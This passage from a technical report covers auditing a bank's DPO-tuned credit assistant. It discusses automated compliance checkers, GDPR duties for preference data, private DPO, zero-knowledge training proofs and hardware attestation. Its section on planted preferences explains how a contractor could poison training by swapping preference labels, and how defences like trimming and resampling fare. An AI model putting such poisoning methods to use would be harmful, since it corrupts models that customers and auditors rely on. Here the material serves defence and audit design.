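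Paul and Nandy accept much of this. They name "misplaced confidence" as the main risk and write that "a passing pipeline certifies only the criteria encoded". They say legal judgement is still necessary. In response, they propose recording every threshold and assumption so that others can contest it.

That is a fair reply, but it depends on somebody contesting them. With self-assessment, an outsider may not open the evidence store for years. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results. The bank could at least let staff outside the tuning team change the thresholds and add tests.

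Those staff should also plant faults. They could swap the chosen and rejected labels in a few thousand pairs, remove every pair that mentions the hardship team, or train on data from an unapproved source, then see whether the pipeline stops each faulty version. If it stops seven of ten, the bank has a rough idea of how much to trust a pass.

### How far automated checkers agree

A second automated checker could be a cheap way to challenge the first, but only if its verdicts are reliable. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) tested five purpose-built assistants and three general systems on 110 questions about the AI Act. Only two of the five consistently beat the general systems. The overall winner came first mainly because its answers were shorter and contained fewer unnecessary citations. It answered 89.1% of the questions fully correctly, about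 the same as GPT-5.5 with a basic document search (89.4%).

One question asked which parts of the Act a contractor should read if it licenses an AI system, fine-tunes it on local data and puts it into service under its own brand. Many companies in regulated sectors are in a similar position. The answers failed at least one requirement in 39 of 48 gradings, often because they left out the duties of deployers.

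There is less evidence on how often checkers agree with each other. Tao and colleagues ran the same six scenarios through eight online questionnaires but did not publish an agreement rate. They found that each of Articles 9 to 15 was missing from at least seven of the 12 checkers in their wider study. One chatbot checker classified a system as prohibited when the checker ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when the checker ran on GPT-5. None of the 12 tested whether a user's description was complete or consistent before giving a result.

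Agreement with experts looks better, at least on written evidence. *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (Bhaladhare, 2026) tested an audit tool on three fictional companies, using 30 controls drawn from security and AI governance standards. Two human assessors agreed on 72.2% of the 90 results, and the tool matched their consensus on 81.1%. A consensus is easier to match than a single assessor because it smooths out individual quirks, so the higher figure doesn't show that the tool is better than a person.

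The same caution applies to a larger study of the AI Act. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), and ten language models then did the same. The models' agreement with the median human rating ranged from 0.62 to 0.86 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median on 113 excerpts. For a bank seeking a second opinion, leniency is more dangerous than strictness, and the weakest model, o3 mini, was more lenient than the median on 54% of excerpts and stricter on only 2%.

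These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. But every model in the study judged documents, so a well-written description of a badly behaved assistant could still earn a high rating. The legal reviewers also disagreed among themselves, scoring 0.65 on a related scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They split most widely over a credit-scoring system's risk management under Article 9, which one reviewer rated 1 and the other two rated 5. The median was 5, the top rating, so a model that also gave a 5 would have counted as agreeing perfectly with the experts.

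## Privacy and proof for preference data: private DPO and verifiable fine-tuning

An auditor who distrusts a written description can ask to see the preference pairs. The bank may reasonably hesitate, because the pairs can contain customers' messages and the opinions of named staff. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) lists prompts, answers, preference labels and context taken from users as possible contents of this data. Private DPO limits what a trained model can reveal about reviewers' choices. Verifiable fine-tuning lets a company prove some facts about a training run without disclosing the data.

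### One record from the mortgage desk

Suppose the bank makes a preference pair from a real chat:

| Field | Entry | Why an auditor wants it | How the bank can reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "I missed two card payments during my chemotherapy. Can I still get a mortgage?" | To judge whether the chosen answer fits the question | Remove the illness |
| Answers | The careful one (chosen) and the reassuring one (rejected) | To see what the model learned | Check for copied personal details |
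| Reviewer | Anna Keller, mortgage desk | To look for bias and trace mistakes | Use a code and store the key separately |
| Reason | "Rejected answer predicts the outcome" | To connect the choice to a rule | Remove names from free text |
| Origin | Chat number and date | To confirm that the question is real | Restrict access and set a deletion date |

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both the customer's data and the reviewer's. The customer wrote to the bank to get an answer, and training a model is a different purpose. The bank may reuse the message only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, the customer consents, or a law allows it. Health data need a further legal ground, usually explicit consent.

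The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means using no more personal data than the purpose needs. The model can learn the same preference from this pair if the prompt mentions only the missed payments, so the bank should remove the mention of chemotherapy before training. A second employee should compare the edited prompt with the original and record the check, because an auditor who sees only the edited version can't tell what changed. Replacing Keller's name with a code is also sensible, but the record is still personal data while the bank holds the key linking the code to the name.

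The conflict is milder when the auditor is a public authority. The EU AI Act lets market surveillance authorities demand access to a high-risk system's training data, so the bank can't withhold the credit assistant's preference pairs from them. A business partner or privately hired auditor has no such right, so a proof that hides the data could be useful in those cases.

### Erasure after training

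A customer can ask the bank to erase her data if, for example, the bank no longer needs the data or she withdraws her consent. The bank can refuse if it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs them for a legal claim. The AI Act's 10-year retention rule may not justify a refusal, because it does not list preference pairs.

Deleting the record does not change the trained model. The right to erasure applies to the model depending on whether it contains personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, advised judging this case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. The board added that an authority could in some cases order a company to delete a model it had trained unlawfully.

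Retraining without the record is the most reliable remedy, and for DPO it is fairly cheap. The bank's 100,000-pair run needs about $1.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which would take 76 GPU-hours at $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and cost about $380 at Thomson Reuters' price. The bank also has to repeat its release tests, which will probably cost much more. It could delete records as requests arrive and retrain every quarter, though a regulator might want faster action if the model can repeat a customer's message.

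### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the result of a computation. Suppose $D$ and $D'$ are datasets that differ in one record, and $M$ is a training procedure that includes random noise. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $O$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

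A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding the limit.

The privacy guarantee depends on what counts as one record. If a record is the whole preference pair, the noise has to hide the prompt, both answers and the choice. If it is only the label, the noise has to hide only which answer the reviewer preferred. To protect a person, the noise has to hide everything that one customer or reviewer contributed.

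*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) protects only the label, which records which of two answers was preferred. The method assumes an attacker already knows the prompt and both answers, and it sets δ to zero. Seeing the trained model can then multiply the attacker's odds of guessing the label by at most $e^\varepsilon$. An attacker who starts with a 50% chance of guessing correctly can reach at most 62% with ε = 0.5 and 73% with ε = 1.

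This protects a single choice much better than it protects a reviewer's habits. If Keller judged 20 pairs, the limit for all of them together is $e^{20 \times 0.5}$, or about 22,000, so an attacker might still learn that she is lenient with young applicants. Jiang and colleagues leave protecting all of a person's choices together to future work.

### Where the noise enters DPO

For each pair, DPO moves the model's parameters in a direction $v$ that favours the chosen answer over the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to ψ, the probability that the model's implicit rewards currently give to the wrong choice. If the reviewer had preferred the other answer, the step would lie on the same line but point the opposite way, with ψ − 1 in place of ψ. All the information about the choice is therefore in one number, and private DPO adds noise only there:

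$$\tilde\psi = \begin{cases} \psi + \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{with probability } \dfrac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} \\[2ex] \psi - 1 - \dfrac{1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Before training, ψ is 0.5 for the mortgage pair. With ε = 1, the noisy value is 1.08 with probability 73% and −1.08 with probability 27%. Someone who saw the step could not be sure which answer Keller chose. The noisy value still averages 0.5, so the errors tend to cancel over a batch of pairs. In practice, the program multiplies the pair's loss by $\tilde\psi/\psi$, here 2.16 or −2.16, which hardly slows training.

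The privacy guarantee weakens with each pass through the data, because each pass adds ε to the total. Three passes at ε = 1 give a total of 3, which raises an attacker's best chance of guessing a choice correctly from 73% to 95%. Ordinary SFT on the chosen answers would also reveal the choices, so Jiang and colleagues train on both answers equally before DPO. For the bank, this means training the model on the forbidden promise as often as on the careful reply.

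The random numbers also have to stay secret, because anyone who had them could remove the noise. A bank that normally puts its training seed in the audit file would have to leave out the seed used for the noise or restrict access to it.

### What the noise costs

Jiang and colleagues tested models with 2.8 billion to 32 billion parameters. These results are for Qwen2.5-3B on a public set of 161,000 preference pairs about helpful and harmless answers. Accuracy is the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer the higher implicit reward, and the margin is the average gap between the two rewards:

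| Training | Protected unit | ε | Accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | None | None | 64.8% | 0.393 |
| Private DPO | Label | 1 | 63.6% | 0.316 |
| Private DPO | Label | 0.5 | 59.4% | 0.154 |
| Random label flipping | Label | 1 | 60.3% | 0.109 |
| Random label flipping | Label | 0.5 | 58.6% | 0.040 |
| Noise on all parameters (DP-SGD) | Whole pair | 16 | 55% | 0.01 |

Private DPO loses little performance at ε = 1. At ε = 0.5, it loses 5.4 points of accuracy and about 60% of the margin, though its written answers decline less in quality. GPT-4.1 preferred them to ordinary DPO's answers in 48.7% of comparisons, and in 40% to 50% across all the small models and datasets tested. Protecting the whole preference pair almost stopped the model from learning, even at ε = 16, where the limit of $e^{16}$ (nearly 9 million) provides very little privacy.

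Ordinary DPO leaked some of the choices in its training data. After training, a simple attack's accuracy at guessing choices rose by 7 to 10 percentage points more on training pairs than on new pairs. With private DPO at ε = 0.5, the difference was less than one point.

Average scores could hide damage to rare rules. At ε = 0.5, each pair has only a 62% chance of pushing the model in the right direction. If ten pairs with equal influence cover the rule about the hardship team, there is a 13% chance that most of them push the wrong way. With 200 such pairs, the chance is negligible.

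The larger problem for the bank is that the method protects only the preference label, which is the least sensitive part of the record. Jiang and colleagues say that protecting labels isn't enough when prompts contain private information, and here the prompt mentions the chemotherapy. Keller's choice is easy to guess anyway because it follows a written rule. Private DPO would make more sense for contested political questions like those in Thomson's training, where a choice can reveal the reviewer's own views. Private DPO also doesn't hide the file from an auditor who opens it.

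### Proving that a run followed its policy

A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without seeing the information behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses such proofs to show that a tuned model came from a known starting model, a fixed dataset and declared training rules. The method covers LoRA training.

Before training, the company commits to its data by hashing every example together with its source, licence and policy tags, then hashing those hashes in pairs until one, called the root, is left. Changing any example would change the root. To show that one example belongs to a set of 100,000, the company needs about 17 other hashes. It publishes the root with hashes of the starting model and of a manifest that lists the training settings and data limits.

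Deleting a record is not enough for erasure if its hash remains, because anyone who can guess a short record can hash the guess and compare it with the stored hash. The bank could include a secret random value in each hash, then delete that value along with the record when a customer requests erasure. The remaining hash would reveal practically nothing about the record, and the root could still be verified.

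The sampling proof shows that each training batch came from the committed data. In public mode, the checker uses a shared seed to work out which examples the program selected. In private mode, the selection is secret, and the proof shows only that every example belongs to the dataset and that each tag's total is within its limit. Private mode added about 6% to the proving time.

For each step, the training proof shows that the program computed the loss and gradient from the selected examples, used the declared optimiser settings and changed only the adapter. Each step's hash connects to the next, so a skipped or repeated step breaks the chain. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the result holds within a stated rounding error. The company then combines the proofs for all steps into one.

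Akgül and colleagues simulated a policy that limited medical items to 5% per epoch (one pass through the data). The auditor asked for the total amount of medical text, checked the proof in under 200 milliseconds and accepted the run without seeing any of the examples. When the team secretly changed the learning rate in other runs, the proofs failed, as they should. Model quality fell only slightly.

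A bank could use the same counters to exclude messages from customers who had objected, or to cap each model's share of the chosen answers.

### The proving bill

Creating the proof takes far longer than checking it. On a server with several large GPUs, proving each training step on 2,048-token examples took 16.8 seconds for a rank-8 adapter and 31.2 seconds for a rank-16 adapter. The bank's 100,000 pairs, in batches of 64, make 1,563 steps, so the proof would take about 7 hours at rank 8 or 14 hours at rank 16. DPO would take longer, because each pair has two answers and the reference model has to process both. Akgül and colleagues describe a DPO version but did not test it.

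The 2025 study also gives the adapter ranks (4, 8 and 16) but neither the name nor the size of the base model. Without these details, its timings are hard to trust, because other systems are much slower. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with only 10 million parameters. In its own benchmarks, proving the main operations of a single forward pass over 512 tokens takes 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A batch of 64 examples with 2,048 tokens each has 256 times as many tokens, and training adds a backward pass. Either the base model in the 2025 study was very small or its proof covers less of the work than the description suggests.

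*VeriLoRA* (2025) also proposes proofs for every LoRA step, partly for companies that outsource tuning. Liang and colleagues consider proofs of whole training runs impractical for large language models today, and propose proving the finished model's test score instead. The bank first commits to the model's parameters. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the bank proves the model's score on them without revealing the parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the proof is estimated to take 131 seconds per 512-token text.

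This prevents the bank from adjusting the model to the test. If the auditor brought 100 preference pairs, the bank would have to evaluate 200 answers, which would take two to three and a half hours for one of the smaller models. However, the score measures how likely the model is to give a particular answer, and a customer may get a different one. The score also provides no information about the training data.

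### Planted preferences

A valid training proof can cover a poisoned dataset. If a dishonest contractor swaps the chosen and rejected labels before the bank commits to the dataset, the proof will still confirm that the bank trained on exactly those pairs. The proof can't detect a false tag either, so the 5% limit on medical items holds only if somebody has tagged the chemotherapy message as medical.

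Private DPO doesn't remove the threat either. Its noise leaves the average training step unchanged, so thousands of swapped labels still push the model toward the behavior the attacker wants. Keeping the labels secret also makes the swapped ones harder to find.

In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) used a simplified model and swapped the labels of 48,000 out of 160,000 pairs, choosing those with the most influence on training. The resulting model's divergence from one trained on clean data was 0.155. Their defence ranks the pairs by how much a swapped label would change training and removes the highest-ranked ones, without trying to identify the false labels. This cut the divergence to 0.018.

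The attack was severe and targeted the pairs that the defence removes. Against an attack aimed at a particular outcome, trimming lowered the divergence by only 9% compared with a standard safeguard, from 0.130 to 0.118. The company also needs an upper limit on the number of swapped labels. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the company discards good data. The guarantee covers a simple model built on fixed text features, so it doesn't extend to a full language model.

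A bank should also be careful with this defence because the pairs with the most influence are those whose answers differ most, such as a clear refusal and an answer that breaks a rule. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, those pairs taught refusals most safely. Having trusted staff judge a random sample again is probably better. If a contractor swapped 3% of the labels, a sample of 100 pairs has a 95% chance of including at least one swapped pair. A contractor whose pairs fail this check unusually often should get a full review.

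### Attestation by hardware

Modern processors offer a form of evidence that requires less computation. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the cloud operator's software cannot read. Through remote attestation, the hardware produces a signed statement of which program is running there, and an outsider can check it before sending any data. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the main platforms. Intel SGX protects a single program, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to the GPU's memory. The alternative, computing on encrypted data, is 100 to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computation.

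Akgül and colleagues found that running their sampling software in a protected area increased training time by 3% to 6%. Most of the training data passed through ordinary memory, so protecting the whole run could slow training more.

| Method | What it establishes | What an outsider still has to trust | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private DPO | The model reveals little about any one choice | That the bank used the method and kept the random numbers secret | 5.4 points of accuracy at ε = 0.5 for Qwen2.5-3B |
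| Verifiable fine-tuning | The run used the committed data and declared settings | The labels and tags | 17 to 31 seconds per step |
| Proof of a result | The fixed model's score on the auditor's texts | That the texts represent real use | 41 to 131 seconds per text |
| Hardware attestation | A known program ran on genuine hardware | The chip maker, the program and its input | 3% to 6% more training time |

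Attestation can also help with the original conflict over the mortgage record. The bank and the auditor could agree on a program that reads all the pairs in a protected area and returns only totals, such as each contractor's share of failed checks or each model's share of the chosen answers. The bank could run the program overnight, and the auditor would get figures from the real data without seeing customers' messages.

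Attackers can sometimes infer secrets from the hardware's timing or memory use, and Forough and colleagues list the speed of protected GPUs for large models as an open problem. Data also lose protection when they leave the protected area, for instance on the way to an unprotected GPU. These weaknesses are easier for most banks to accept than hours of generating proofs with software that nobody has tested on a model of known size. The auditor still has to read the program, because the signed statement only identifies it and can't show that it counts the right things.
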